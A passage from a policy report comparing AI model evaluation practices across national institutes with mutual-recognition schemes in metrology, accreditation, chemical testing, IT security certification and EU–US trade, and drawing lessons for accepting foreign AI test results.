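Members had not settled five questions: whether evaluations should be based on a model of how harm would occur, what to prioritise when money is short, how much information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems rather than just models. By July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), individual members had published papers on three of them: Singapore on testing systems, Canada on sharing information and France on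 priorities. Canada argued for sharing as much as possible except details that could help someone build a weapon or get around safeguards. These proposals don't commit the other members.

### The rules in the first best practice document

The Network completed its first best practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document covers automated tests of language models and is written for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks.

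The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes between generating answers and scoring them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. The prompts and settings used to generate answers may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. In the pilot, picking out the final answer on GSM8K was part of scoring, so the institutes should have done it the same way. The prompts on SQuAD2.0 were part of generation, so they could legitimately differ, provided that each institute said what it was trying to measure.

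The document divides the questions into three sets: two to five for exploring the model's behaviour, others for tuning, and the rest for the final score. No question should appear in more than one set, and evaluators shouldn't look at the final set while tuning. If the American institute had tuned its SQuAD2.0 prompt on the questions it used for its score, part of its lead could have come from fitting the prompt to those questions.

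Evaluators should also keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the automatic grader's logs. They should record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all relevant settings, and label each run as a trial or a final test. Another laboratory would need these records to find the cause of a discrepancy, as the three institutes did in the pilot.

The rule on uncertainty is much less detailed. Evaluators should report error bars, run several trials per question and, where possible, calculate beforehand how many questions they need. But they don't have to say whether an interval applies to the questions in the test or to the wider population of similar questions. They also don't have to include uncertainty about the grader, even though the language exercise showed that the grader can halve a failure rate.

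The document excludes:

- the interpretation of results
- the design of new evaluations
- red-team testing of safeguards
- AI agents, although many of the practices apply to them too
- expert assessment of specialised abilities
- propensities, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies
- open-world evaluations, which the Network calls an emerging field

These exclusions cover much of what governments most want to know about dangerous models, although it is reasonable to start with the simplest tests. They also cover much of the Network's own work, including the jailbreak tests of February 2025 and the agent tests of July 2025. The pilot's mathematics and reading tests are within the main scope.

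### What ten jurisdictions have agreed

The Network has agreed on how to run and report some tests. This helps because a regulator who receives a score with its settings, logs and uncertainty can find out what the score refers to and try to reproduce it. But members have not yet shown in a joint exercise that following the guidance makes their results agree. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues found no published exercise later than the one of July 2025. The British and American test of Kimi K3 in 2026 involved only two members. The Network plans further guidance, particularly on agents, and also has a role under the Paris Declaration of November 2026.

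The members have not agreed on what result is acceptable. Neither the consensus points nor the best practice document sets a pass mark or a capability threshold, and the Network warned against reading its February 2025 results as evidence of whether a model was fit for release. Even with a common pass mark, governments would need to agree more closely on how to judge individual responses, since annotators following shared guidelines could still disagree about whether the same kind of answer was harmful.

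The members also have not agreed whose result counts. Two institutes could follow all the rules and still report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, as the UK (73.3%) and the US (82.7%) did in 2024. With good documentation, a third government could see why the scores differ, but it would still have to decide which one to use. No member has committed to accepting another's score instead of running the test again.

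## How laboratories and certificates are recognised across borders

In 1999 the institutes that keep national measurement standards, such as NIST in the United States and PTB in Germany, agreed to recognise each other's results, which the Network's members have not done. If Mexico's institute calibrates a weight with an uncertainty that the other institutes have approved, PTB recognises the certificate without repeating the measurement.

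*Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), or the CIPM MRA, is an agreement of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which works under the Metre Convention, a treaty of 1875. Institutes that sign it recognise the published evidence of how closely their national standards agree. They can also choose to recognise each other's calibration certificates, and most of the agreement's practical value comes from this optional part.

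### From a comparison to a recognised certificate

An institute's certificates gain recognition in five steps:

1. A committee of specialists chooses a key comparison, which tests the main measuring techniques in a field. One institute writes the protocol and circulates an object, such as a weight or a voltage standard, for the others to measure.
2. The committee sets a reference value from the results, normally by the method that the protocol proposed.
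3. Each institute receives a degree of equivalence. This is the difference between its result and the reference value, together with the uncertainty of that difference at the 95% level.
4. The institute declares what it can offer its customers. Each claim names a quantity, a range and an uncertainty, such as "weights from 1 to 10 kg, to within one part in ten million" (an invented example). Specialists from the institute's own region review the claim, and then specialists from other regions do.
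5. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, publishes the comparison results and the approved claims in a public database. The other institutes recognise certificates that fall within those claims.

If institutes have to measure the same object in turn, a worldwide comparison usually includes at most three from each region. The rest take part in regional comparisons, which share some participants with the worldwide one. Suppose a shared participant's result was 2 micrograms above the worldwide reference value, and another institute in its regional comparison gets a result 3 micrograms higher than the shared participant's. The second institute is then about 5 micrograms above the worldwide value. The real calculation also includes the uncertainty in linking the two comparisons.

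Even a perfectly defined unit requires comparisons between institutes. The kilogram now has such a definition, but institutes put it into practice with different kinds of equipment and get slightly different results. According to its progress report for 2025, BIPM completed the third key comparison of these results that year, with ten participants and 18 travelling weights. It produced a new consensus value for the kilogram, which BIPM was preparing to apply from March 2026.

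### Rules that make a comparison hard to game

BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) gives the rules for running a comparison. An institute must submit a complete uncertainty budget with its result, or the organisers leave the result out of the draft report. If a result looks wrong, they ask the institute to check for numerical errors without revealing whether it is too high or too low, or by how much. Once participants have seen each other's results, an institute can correct a typing error but can't withdraw a bad result unless the cause lies outside its own work, such as a fault in the object sent between participants.

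In the Network's 2024 pilot, Singapore corrected its first GSM8K score after seeing the other institutes' work. Under these rules, it would have known only that its result looked wrong and would have had to find the fault itself.

The protocol covers how to handle the object and report the result, but it may let each institute choose how to measure, because the aim is to compare what the institutes can do. The agreed prompts and shared platform in the Network's later exercises therefore made those exercises weaker checks of each institute's ability. BIPM would probably class all three exercises as pilot studies, a category for new fields and for training. Pilot studies are not normally enough to support a capability claim.

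If a poor result contradicts an institute's published claim, the regional organisation has 90 days to present a plan for fixing the problem. If the problem persists six months after its discovery, the organisation must ask for the claim to be greyed out in the database. The institute can also withdraw the service or state a larger uncertainty.

In addition to comparisons, BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023) requires evidence that an institute's measurements are traceable to the international system of units. The institute must also have a quality management system, which the regional organisation reviews in full at least every five years.

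### The size and limits of the arrangement

At the end of 2025, the database contained 1,259 key comparisons and 751 supplementary ones, which cover more specific needs. It also contained 26,157 capability claims, or about 13 for every comparison. Institutes can't run a separate comparison for everything they measure, so each protocol states which claims the comparison can support. A good result for a 1 kg weight is also evidence about a 2 kg weight, because the technique is the same. AI evaluators don't yet know how far a result on one test applies to others. If two institutes agree on GSM8K, which has answer keys, that is weak evidence that they would agree on a jailbreak test, where a grader must judge each response.

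The BIPM report puts the number of participating institutes at 258, but the parts it lists add up to 261: signatories from 64 member states, 36 associates and four international organisations, plus 157 institutes that the signatories designated. BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021) also gave a total of 258, and its parts did add up to that number, so the total in the later report may be out of date. The arrangement started in 1999 with signatories from 38 states and two international organisations.

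The CIPM MRA is not a treaty and creates no binding rights or obligations in national or international law. A signature covers the measurement institute and any institutes it represents, but not necessarily the country's regulators. The institute that made a measurement remains solely responsible for it.

The arrangement built on existing trust between institutes. CIPM allowed them to start with provisional degrees of equivalence, based on comparisons they had carried out since about 1988, so they had roughly ten years of results before they promised to recognise anything. The Network, by contrast, has published only three joint exercises, all since November 2024.

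### When do two results agree?

Laboratories need a rule for deciding whether a difference between two results is too large. ISOBudgets' *How to Calculate Normalized Error* gives the usual formula:

*E*ₙ = (*x* − *r*) / √(*U*ₓ² + *U*ᵣ²)

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *r* is the reference value, and *U*ₓ and *U*ᵣ are their expanded uncertainties, normally at the 95% level. The result is satisfactory if the absolute value of *E*ₙ is at most 1.

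Suppose a reference laboratory finds that a model solves 70% of a set of hacking tasks, give or take 5 points. Another laboratory gets 62%. The verdict depends on the uncertainty it states:

| Laboratory's result | Difference from 70% | Combined uncertainty | Size of *E*ₙ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% ± 4 | 8 points | 6.4 points | 1.25 | Fails |
| 62% ± 7 | 8 points | 8.6 points | 0.93 | Passes |
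| 62% ± 15 | 8 points | 15.8 points | 0.51 | Passes |

The change from 4 to 7 points may be an honest correction. If the laboratory forgot to include disagreement between graders, which has an expanded uncertainty of 5.7 points, the correct total is √(4² + 5.7²), or about 7 points. In that case, the two laboratories' results were compatible, and the first verdict was wrong because the stated uncertainty was too small.

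But the corrected result is less useful. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve 67% of the tasks. The original range of 58–66% would have put the model below that limit, but the corrected range of 55–69% includes it, so the regulator can't tell whether the model needs the safeguards. A laboratory that states an uncertainty of 15 points would pass the comparison with any score from about 54% to 86%, but its results would be little help in making such decisions.

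In *Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data*, Frahm and Wright (2022) found that poor comparisons of flow, temperature and pressure had been easier to pass, because an unstable travelling object or unsteady measurements make *E*ₙ smaller. They support criteria with a third verdict, "inconclusive", and when they applied these to recent comparisons, some passes became inconclusive. That verdict would suit AI tests, because a cloud provider may change how it runs a model between one laboratory's test and the next.

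In metrology, customers also discourage laboratories from overstating their uncertainty. The database lists every institute's claims, so a manufacturer that needs precise weights can choose an institute with a smaller uncertainty. An AI comparison could discourage overstatement by setting a maximum uncertainty in advance.

Whether two results agree also depends on which uncertainty is used. In the earlier example with 198 science questions and ten trials each, the expanded uncertainty was about 0.9 points for benchmark accuracy and 5 points for generalized accuracy. If two laboratories ran those questions and their scores differed by 3 points, *E*ₙ would be 2.4 with the benchmark uncertainty and 0.4 with the generalized one. The benchmark uncertainty is the right one here because both laboratories used the same questions, so the two results disagree.

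By this criterion, the British and American GSM8K scores in the Network's pilot, 94.8% and 96.4%, don't quite agree. If the published ± figures of 0.6 and 0.5 are standard errors, doubling them to get expanded uncertainties gives an *E*ₙ of 1.02. If they are already expanded uncertainties, *E*ₙ is about 2. A gap of 1.6 points may not matter to a regulator, though.

### Accreditation, the layer for everyday testing

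Most tests of toys, food, medical devices and building materials take place in ordinary laboratories rather than national metrology institutes. Accreditation gives foreign buyers a reason to trust these laboratories. It is formal confirmation by an authorised body that a laboratory or certifier is competent for stated tasks, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in paint needs separate accreditation to test whether pyjamas catch fire.

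The standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. It requires, among other things, impartiality, competent staff, suitable equipment, valid methods and an evaluation of measurement uncertainty. Other standards apply to certifiers and to the accreditation bodies themselves:

| Body | Main standard | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing or calibration laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Accreditation body |
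| Certifier of management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Accreditation body |
| Certifier of products, processes and services | ISO/IEC 17065 | Accreditation body |
| Organiser of proficiency tests | ISO/IEC 17043 | Accreditation body |
| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies from other countries |

The peer evaluation in the last row makes the system international. Experts from other countries' accreditation bodies check whether a country's own body assesses laboratories properly. If Canada's body trusts Vietnam's, it doesn't have to inspect Vietnamese laboratories itself.

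The two layers depend on each other. A paint laboratory's balance is traceable to a national institute whose claims are listed in the BIPM database, and accreditation is evidence that the laboratory uses the balance correctly.

### Proficiency tests, and what to do with only three laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to compare their results with those of others, where suitable comparisons exist. The usual way is proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same item to many laboratories and scores them against criteria fixed beforehand. EA's *Guidelines for the assessment of the appropriateness of small interlaboratory comparisons* (2026) notes that the item can be a data set, so the format is open to AI tests. (EA is the European association of accreditation bodies.)

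New fields often have too few laboratories for a proper scheme. EA defines a comparison as small if it has at most seven participants, and all the results in the Network's 2024 pilot came from three institutes. With so few participants, EA warns against using their average as the reference value, because one bad result changes it too much. The average of the three first GSM8K scores was 93.7%. Measured against that average, Singapore's 89.9% was 3.8 points too low, but correcting it raised it by 6.3 points.

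EA's advice depends on what reference value is available. The best is an independent value with documented traceability. If none exists, the organiser may be able to use a less certain value, such as one confirmed by laboratories with more expertise, after assessing the risks. Without any reliable value, scores should serve only as information, though the laboratories can still learn how much their results vary and whether one laboratory's results stand out. This last case applies to the AI exercises, which had no reference value.

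AI evaluators could do better for one part of their work, grading responses. An organiser could store 1,000 responses from a model, have a panel of experts grade them and send them to laboratories without the grades. If the panel judged 8% of the responses harmful and a laboratory reported 4%, the laboratory would know that its grader was missing harmful responses. The reference value would depend on the experts' judgement and would need its own uncertainty estimate. The test also wouldn't show whether the laboratory can run a model properly, which was the problem with Singapore's first GSM8K score.

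### One arrangement since January 2026

Until the end of 2025, ILAC ran the international accreditation arrangement mainly for laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF ran the one mainly for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over from both on 1 January 2026. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026) explains that one recognition arrangement now covers everything the two old ones did, and that existing accreditations remain valid. Six regional organisations continue to support peer evaluations. According to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, the new organisation promotes the acceptance of results from more than 70,000 accredited laboratories.

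Germany did not join the organisation at once. Its accreditation body, DAkkS (2026), attended the April meeting in Prague as an observer. DAkkS had announced in December 2025 that it intended to join, but the European accreditation bodies first wanted changes to the statutes, and a vote on these was planned for June. The economics ministry makes the final decision on German membership.

### Recognition needs a law or a contract

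Accreditation bodies can agree that each other's work is equivalent, but they can't oblige a regulator to accept a certificate. DAkkS stresses that recognition takes effect only if a government refers to the arrangement in law or a voluntary scheme does so by contract. IAF therefore advised regulators to prepare to mention the new arrangement in their laws and regulations.

Suppose two countries require a safety test for medical chatbots. The first country's law accepts a report from any laboratory accredited by a member of the global arrangement. The second country's law accepts reports only from laboratories that its own ministry has approved. If a foreign laboratory has the accreditation but not the ministry's approval, a developer can use its report in the first country but has to pay for a new test in the second, even if the laboratory is excellent. A hospital chain could apply the first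 country's rule without a law by writing it into its purchasing contracts.

Regulators may have good reasons not to accept foreign tests, such as doubts about the test itself or about who would be liable for a mistake. In some industries, they have nevertheless agreed to accept them.

### What accreditation already covers in AI

The accreditation system already includes some AI certificates. *Strengthening Global Trust through Accreditation* (2025), an overview by the Asia-Pacific accreditation organisation APAC, lists AI management systems among the subjects for certification, alongside food safety and anti-bribery systems. The standard for AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42001. A company that follows it sets policies for AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and regularly checks whether its procedures work. A certifier audits these arrangements and issues a certificate.

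The certificate covers the organisation's management system, not the safety of any model. A helmet factory can have good quality management and still sell a helmet that cracks on impact, which is why helmets are impact-tested separately. Similarly, a certified AI developer might have excellent procedures for investigating harmful responses and still have a model that produces many of them. The certificate contains no failure rate or capability score, so a regulator can't use it to compare two models. It does provide some evidence that the company will notice and deal with problems, which a one-off benchmark score can't.

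Armilla, which insures AI systems, similarly argues that ISO/IEC 42001 and several other frameworks describe what responsible organisations should do, but that buyers still lack reusable ways to measure how AI systems perform. Armilla has an interest in such measurements, but the distinction is correct.

A laboratory could in principle seek ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for a particular AI test. The assessors would want a documented method, an uncertainty for the result and, where possible, comparisons with other laboratories. Meeting these requirements would address many of the faults in the Network's exercises, such as answer-extraction errors and missing error bars. It would do less to establish that the test is valid. Even if an accredited laboratory ran AILuminate perfectly, the grade would still only be relative.

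### The Appia Foundation

On 17 June 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched an industry body called the Appia Foundation to supply the missing criteria (Linux Foundation, 2026). Its 13 founding members are the AI developers OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, the chip designer Arm, the payments company Mastercard, the industrial and telecoms firms Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron, Mitsubishi Electric and Ericsson, the insurer Armilla AI, the certifier Nemko and the compliance-software firm Naaia. They do not include Anthropic, Meta or any Chinese company.

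Appia's specifications are to have two layers. "Requirements and Guidance" will state what an AI system or its maker has to do, building on existing international standards. "Assessment Enablement" will explain how an assessor can check it. For example, a requirement might be that a recruitment tool treats men and women equally. The assessment layer could then specify which applications to test, how many, and how large a difference in results counts as a failure. (This example is invented.)

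The specifications will also be modular, so that each company has to provide evidence only for its own part of a system. Nemko Digital (2026), part of a testing and certification group and a founding member, describes how companies could reuse evidence along the supply chain. Suppose a hospital buys an appointment chatbot from a software firm, which built it on another company's model. The model's developer provides evidence about the model, and the software firm passes this on with evidence about its own instructions and the connection to patient records. The hospital then has to show only that its staff use and supervise the chatbot properly.

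This could save much repeated testing, but evidence about a model holds only under the conditions of the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed by about 30 points when only the test setup changed. If the software firm retrains the model or gives it new tools, the developer's result may no longer apply. Appia's specifications will therefore need a rule for which changes invalidate old evidence. Nemko Digital says the specifications will give companies a shared way to name the part of a system that a piece of evidence refers to, which is a necessary first step.

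OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment of a leading model should disclose, including the exact system, its tools and test setup, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. With this information, a company further down the supply chain could at least check whether its own version matches the one the evaluator tested. OpenAI also hopes Appia will help national institutes trust each other's work.

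Meeting Appia's criteria will be a technical result and won't by itself satisfy any law. The foundation has not decided whether to run its own certification schemes. It planned to publish its full white paper and detailed specifications in August 2026, followed by a webinar in September and a conference in the autumn. It is unclear whether the detailed specifications have been published.

### Can industry write its own criteria?

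One objection to Appia is that companies are writing the criteria for judging their own products. According to the Appia Foundation's *Translating global standards into assessable criteria for the AI value chain*, members write the specifications in working groups open to all members. An advisory board will include academia, government and civil society, but the foundation had not yet formed it at launch. Ten of the 13 founders build AI, supply the computing behind it or use it in their businesses. The others include firms that sell assessments and compliance tools and would gain business if demand for assessments grew.

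There are reasons to take the work seriously. Engineers at AI companies know better than most outsiders how the systems fail, and anyone will be able to read the published specifications. The members' interests also differ. An insurer loses money if weak criteria make a risky system look safe, and a company such as Siemens wants reliable evidence about the models it buys.

Metrology institutes also write their own rules and review each other's claims. They are more credible because they regularly measure the same object without knowing the others' results, and they can't withdraw a bad result. Appia has announced nothing comparable. It could come closer to this by requiring tests from independent accredited laboratories that take part in proficiency tests. Its criteria would also be more convincing if they included numerical limits that some members' products fail to meet.

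## When regulators accept foreign tests: chemicals, IT security and EU–US trade

Accreditation can persuade a regulator that a foreign laboratory is competent, but it doesn't oblige the regulator to accept the laboratory's results. Governments have agreed to accept foreign results under three arrangements, which cover chemicals, the security of IT products and several kinds of goods traded between the EU and the United States. The chemicals system has worked for more than 40 years, while parts of the EU–US agreement never came into operation.

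### Accepting the data but not the decision

Before a company can sell a new pesticide, regulators want to know whether it causes cancer, harms fish or persists in soil. If countries require even slightly different test methods, the company may have to repeat an animal study. Under the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), data from a laboratory in one member country "shall be accepted in other Member countries for purposes of assessment" if the laboratory follows the agreed test methods and good laboratory practice. Such decisions bind every member that did not abstain from the vote, according to the OECD.

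Countries must accept the data, but each still chooses which tests a company must submit, interprets the results and decides whether to allow the chemical. Two authorities can therefore agree on a measurement and still reach different decisions, as limits on pesticides in drinking water show. The EU allows at most 0.1 micrograms of any single pesticide per litre, while the United States allows 3 micrograms of the weedkiller atrazine per litre. A sample with 1 microgram of atrazine per litre would fail in the EU and pass in the United States.

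Two governments could likewise accept the same AI test score but require extra safeguards at different thresholds. Countries that accept data on these terms still decide how much risk to tolerate, which probably explains why so many were willing to sign.

### What makes a foreign study acceptable

The OECD has agreed more than 160 test guidelines, which specify what to measure and how. Agreement can take years. In 1995, experts saw the need for a standard test of how chemicals affect duckweed, a small floating plant. Several laboratories tried out a method, twelve countries commented on the first draft, and experts then argued about the test's length, the vessel's size and the light. The guideline went to the OECD's governing council in March 2006, as the OECD's *Draft Decision of the Council Supplementing the Decision of the Council* (2006) records.

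Experts revising a related test on algae disagreed about which quantities to report. Some wanted only the average growth rate, while others also wanted the area under the growth curve and the final mass of algae. They took about seven years to settle the revision. Established methods can also contain mistakes. In 2003 the OECD's staff found errors in a program that accompanied a test for acute poisoning.

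Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules for how a laboratory plans, runs, records and archives a study. Regulators began adopting such rules in the 1970s, after American investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing firm, had fabricated results. A GLP study has a written plan, a named director responsible for the whole study, and quality assurance staff who take no part in conducting it. The laboratory keeps its raw data so others can check the final report against them.

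Government inspectors do that checking. Under a 1989 OECD act, reprinted in the OECD's *Guidance for GLP Monitoring Authorities* (1995), every country that wants recognition must inspect its laboratories and audit individual studies. Inspectors can recommend that a regulator reject a study. They must have no financial interest in the laboratory, the study or the company that paid for it. Because they also see trade secrets, their reports go only to regulators and the organisations concerned unless the confidential parts are removed.

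This is useful for AI because much of the data under the chemicals system comes from companies that want to sell the product or from laboratories they pay. Regulators accept the data because an inspector can examine the original records. A government could likewise accept an AI developer's own test if a public inspector had seen the complete logs, even if the developer kept the test questions secret. Foreign governments had no such check on METR's investigation of Anthropic, in which evidence was redacted.

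Like accreditation, GLP does not guarantee that a test is valid. In the dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, academic toxicologists objected that regulators gave too much weight to industry studies because those studies followed GLP, even though their methods could miss effects that other studies had found.

### Who belongs, and what it saves

The system covers the OECD's 38 members and seven other countries that have become full adherents: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. China, a major chemical producer, is not on the OECD list.

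A country outside the OECD joins in stages. It first becomes a provisional adherent and must accept other countries' data, although they don't yet have to accept its data. It sets up an inspection programme, and its staff can attend training and observe evaluations elsewhere. Three foreign experts then visit to evaluate the programme. If the OECD is satisfied, the country can become a full adherent, and all the others must then accept its data.

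Even for OECD members, other countries have to accept data only from programmes that have passed an evaluation, and only for the products that a programme covers. If a country's inspectors cover pesticides but not cosmetics, other countries don't have to accept its cosmetics data. Foreign inspectors re-evaluate each programme every ten years, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. Companies are also encouraged to report any country that rejects a study from another member. In April 2025 the OECD working group discussed reports on five evaluation visits and approved an evaluation of Switzerland that found no deviations, according to the Swiss Notification Authority for Chemicals.

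The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* puts the net saving at about €309 million a year, after costs of about €8 million. The figure, from 2019, covers the OECD's whole programme on chemical safety, but nearly all of it comes from tests that companies don't have to repeat. Pesticides account for two-thirds. Companies introduced 11 new ones a year, sold them in an average of 3.5 regions of the world and spent €21.5 million on testing each. In a survey, industry estimated that without the system, regulators in the other 2.5 regions would have rejected 35% of the data. The saving is therefore:

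11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €207 million

The 35% is the weak point, because nobody has observed the situation it describes. At 20%, the saving on pesticides would be €118 million, still many times the cost of the programme. The OECD considers 35% cautious, since regulators would be unlikely to accept so much data from unfamiliar methods.

### Security certificates for IT products

Software resembles AI more closely than pesticides do, because developers keep changing it and details of how to attack it can help criminals. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. An approved laboratory examines the product, then a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

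A protection profile sets out the threats that a type of product must resist and the security functions it needs. For disk encryption, one threat is a thief who has stolen a switched-off laptop. Without a common profile, a developer can write its own list of security claims and leave out an inconvenient threat, so two certified firewalls may have met different requirements. The EU's Code of Practice for AI has the same weakness, because each developer defines its own risk tiers.

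Certificates can also include an evaluation assurance level (EAL), from EAL 1 (basic functional testing) to EAL 7 (formal, mathematical verification of the design). The level describes how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, not how secure it is. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL 4 certificate in October 2002, and the following August the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. An AI evaluator could use a similar scale to describe how much effort went into elicitation, provided readers didn't mistake it for a scale of safety.

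Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, some members produce certificates and others only recognise them. Common Criteria India's *International Partners* calls the two groups authorizing and consuming participants. Before a country can produce recognised certificates, experts from existing members observe its certification body at work. A similar division would suit the Network, because members that don't run models themselves could benefit from others' results without first building a full laboratory.

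The members of the Common Criteria (2000) arrangement already had reasons to trust one another. The signatories included the Australian, New Zealand and Canadian signals intelligence agencies and a division of Norway's defence command. The arrangement is not legally binding, unlike the OECD decision on chemicals.

### Why members narrowed recognition in 2014

CCRA members used to recognise each other's certificates up to EAL 4. A narrower rule replaced this in September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Members now recognise a product certificate if it follows a collaborative protection profile, which experts from several countries and companies write together. They recognise other certificates only up to EAL 2, optionally with a check on how the developer handles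 reported flaws.

The United States had argued that higher-level evaluations were slow, costly and hard to compare. At those levels, more depends on the evaluators' skill in finding weaknesses, so two good laboratories can reach different verdicts. A shared profile reduces this problem by specifying what to test for a given type of product. Similarly, AI evaluators could probably recognise each other's results on a fixed set of tasks long before they could recognise a general verdict such as "low risk".

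A smaller group of European countries went further in their own agreement, SOG-IS (1999), and recognised certificates at higher levels. They later kept doing so for products such as smart cards, where their laboratories had a lot of shared experience. The European Commission built the EU's present Common Criteria scheme on that agreement. A worldwide arrangement for AI could similarly leave room for closer recognition among a few institutes that have tested models together for years.

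Both arrangements have exceptions for national security. A Common Criteria member may decline to recognise a certificate for a product that will protect classified information. In SOG-IS, the exception applies "in respect of that application only", so a government that rejects a foreign certificate for a firewall on a military network can't use the exception to reject the same certificate for a hospital. A similarly narrow exception would matter for AI, since governments could describe almost any powerful model as a security concern.

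### Software that changes and tests that must stay secret

A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product in a stated configuration. If the developer patches a flaw, the new version is safer, but the certificate doesn't cover it. The developer can submit an analysis of the change to the national body, which extends the certificate if it agrees that the effect on security is minor. A major change requires a new evaluation.

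The same rule would be harder to apply to AI. An engineer can often trace which parts of a firewall a patch affects, but nobody can reliably predict how retraining will change a model's behaviour. Small changes outside the model matter too, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. A workable rule for AI would have to rely on retesting, for example with a short, fixed set of tests after every update and a full re-evaluation if the results changed by more than an agreed amount.

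SOG-IS requires evaluators to use agreed, publicly available criteria and methods. But European smart-card evaluators also keep a detailed catalogue of attack methods that they share only with approved organisations. The public can read what a card must withstand without learning the latest way to break one. AI evaluators could similarly publish a test's definition, scoring rule and uncertainty while restricting the tasks themselves. Regulators outside the trusted group with access to the tasks would have to rely on its members, so admission to the group would be a political decision as well as a technical one.

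### The EU–US agreement, sector by sector

The 1998 mutual recognition agreement between the European Community and the United States covered six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and pharmaceutical manufacturing. In the first three, each side kept its own product rules rather than seek common ones, and let bodies on the other side check products against them.

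This worked for telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether a laptop disturbs a nearby radio, for example), which laboratories test by measuring physical quantities such as field strength. The US Federal Communications Commission was also starting to let private bodies certify equipment, so accepting European ones was a modest extension of a domestic reform. Trade became easier partly because of the agreement and partly because new European rules soon let manufacturers declare for themselves that most such equipment complied.

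The annex on electrical safety never came into operation, although that field also has well-established tests. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires independent laboratories to approve many electrical products used at work, and it insisted on assessing those laboratories itself. European governments thought their own approval of a laboratory should be enough. American exporters had little reason to press for a compromise, since they could already sell most of these products in Europe by declaring that the products met European requirements. Good test methods were therefore not enough when OSHA didn't accept Europe's way of choosing laboratories and only European exporters had much to gain.

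For medicines, the agreement covered factory inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three years to decide whether each European country's inspectorate was equivalent to its own, but the period ended in 2001 without a working arrangement. The FDA would have had to examine more than a dozen inspectorates, and the number grew as the EU expanded.

As more medicine production moved to countries such as India and China, the EU and US had more reason to rely on each other's inspections. Inspecting a well-run factory in Germany or New Jersey used staff who could have visited a riskier site. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clear authority to rely on foreign inspectorates, and from 2014 FDA staff observed European audits of those inspectorates. The EU and US amended the annex in 2017. The FDA recognised the inspectorates of eight EU countries that November and of all 28 by July 2019.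 Each side still decides which medicines to approve and may inspect a factory itself.

### Which conditions AI testing meets

The arrangements that worked all had a narrow object of recognition:

| Arrangement | What an authority accepts from abroad | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Data from an agreed test in an inspected laboratory | Which tests to require, what the data mean and whether to allow the chemical |
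| IT security | A certificate that one version of a product meets stated requirements | Whether the product suits its own networks |
| EU–US telecommunications | A certificate that equipment meets the importer's rules | What those rules are |
| EU–US medicines | The result of a factory inspection | Whether to approve the medicine |

AI evaluators could meet this condition now by reporting, for example, the share of a fixed set of hacking tasks that a named version of a model solved in a named test setup. A government could accept that figure without accepting the developer's or another government's view of whether the model is safe.

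Only some AI tests have stable methods. Evaluators can specify a mathematics benchmark with an answer key fairly completely, but tests of agents, jailbreaks and human uplift are still changing. If an AI test took as long to agree on as the duckweed test, developers would have replaced the models it was designed for many times over. Governments could still agree on rules for planning and recording studies without waiting for every test method, because those rules could stay the same while the tests change. Most of GLP consists of such rules, which apply whatever a study measures, and the Network's best practice document already contains similar ones on record-keeping.

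AI testing largely lacks comparable regulators. The Network's members differ in their legal powers and in whether they have shown that they can run a model themselves. The medicines annex shows how much comparability matters, since it took 19 years to become workable even though both sides had inspected drug factories for decades. AI testing also has no foreign experts who visit a national programme and decide whether others should rely on it. These inspections are probably the most useful feature to copy early, because they would show governments where their institutes differ before anyone had to accept a result.

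AI companies have only some commercial reason to join a recognition agreement. They sell the same models in many countries and would rather not hand their most sensitive systems to a dozen testing bodies. But recognition saves money only when several governments require the same test. Pesticide companies faced such legal requirements, so recognition could save them millions of euros in repeat testing. Most governments don't yet require an independent test before a developer releases a general-purpose model. Until they do, an agreement would remove little duplication, and developers have less reason to accept inspections in return.

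## National measurement programmes and the Paris Declaration of 2026

In 2026 China, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU were each developing their own ways to measure AI. In the Paris Declaration of 9 November, governments and several leading AI companies promised to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. The national programmes have staff, budgets or legal force, but so far the common framework has none of these.

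### China's plan for AI metrology

In late May 2026, China's market regulator and its planning agency issued a guideline on AI metrology. *两部门发文围绕六大部分系统布局,聚焦人工智能测量问题* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, lists three problems that prompted it: nobody has settled which quantities to measure, laboratories use different methods, and results are hard to trace to a reference. Perrier found the same gaps in measurand, procedure and traceability in AI testing generally.

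Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026) gives the guideline's six areas:

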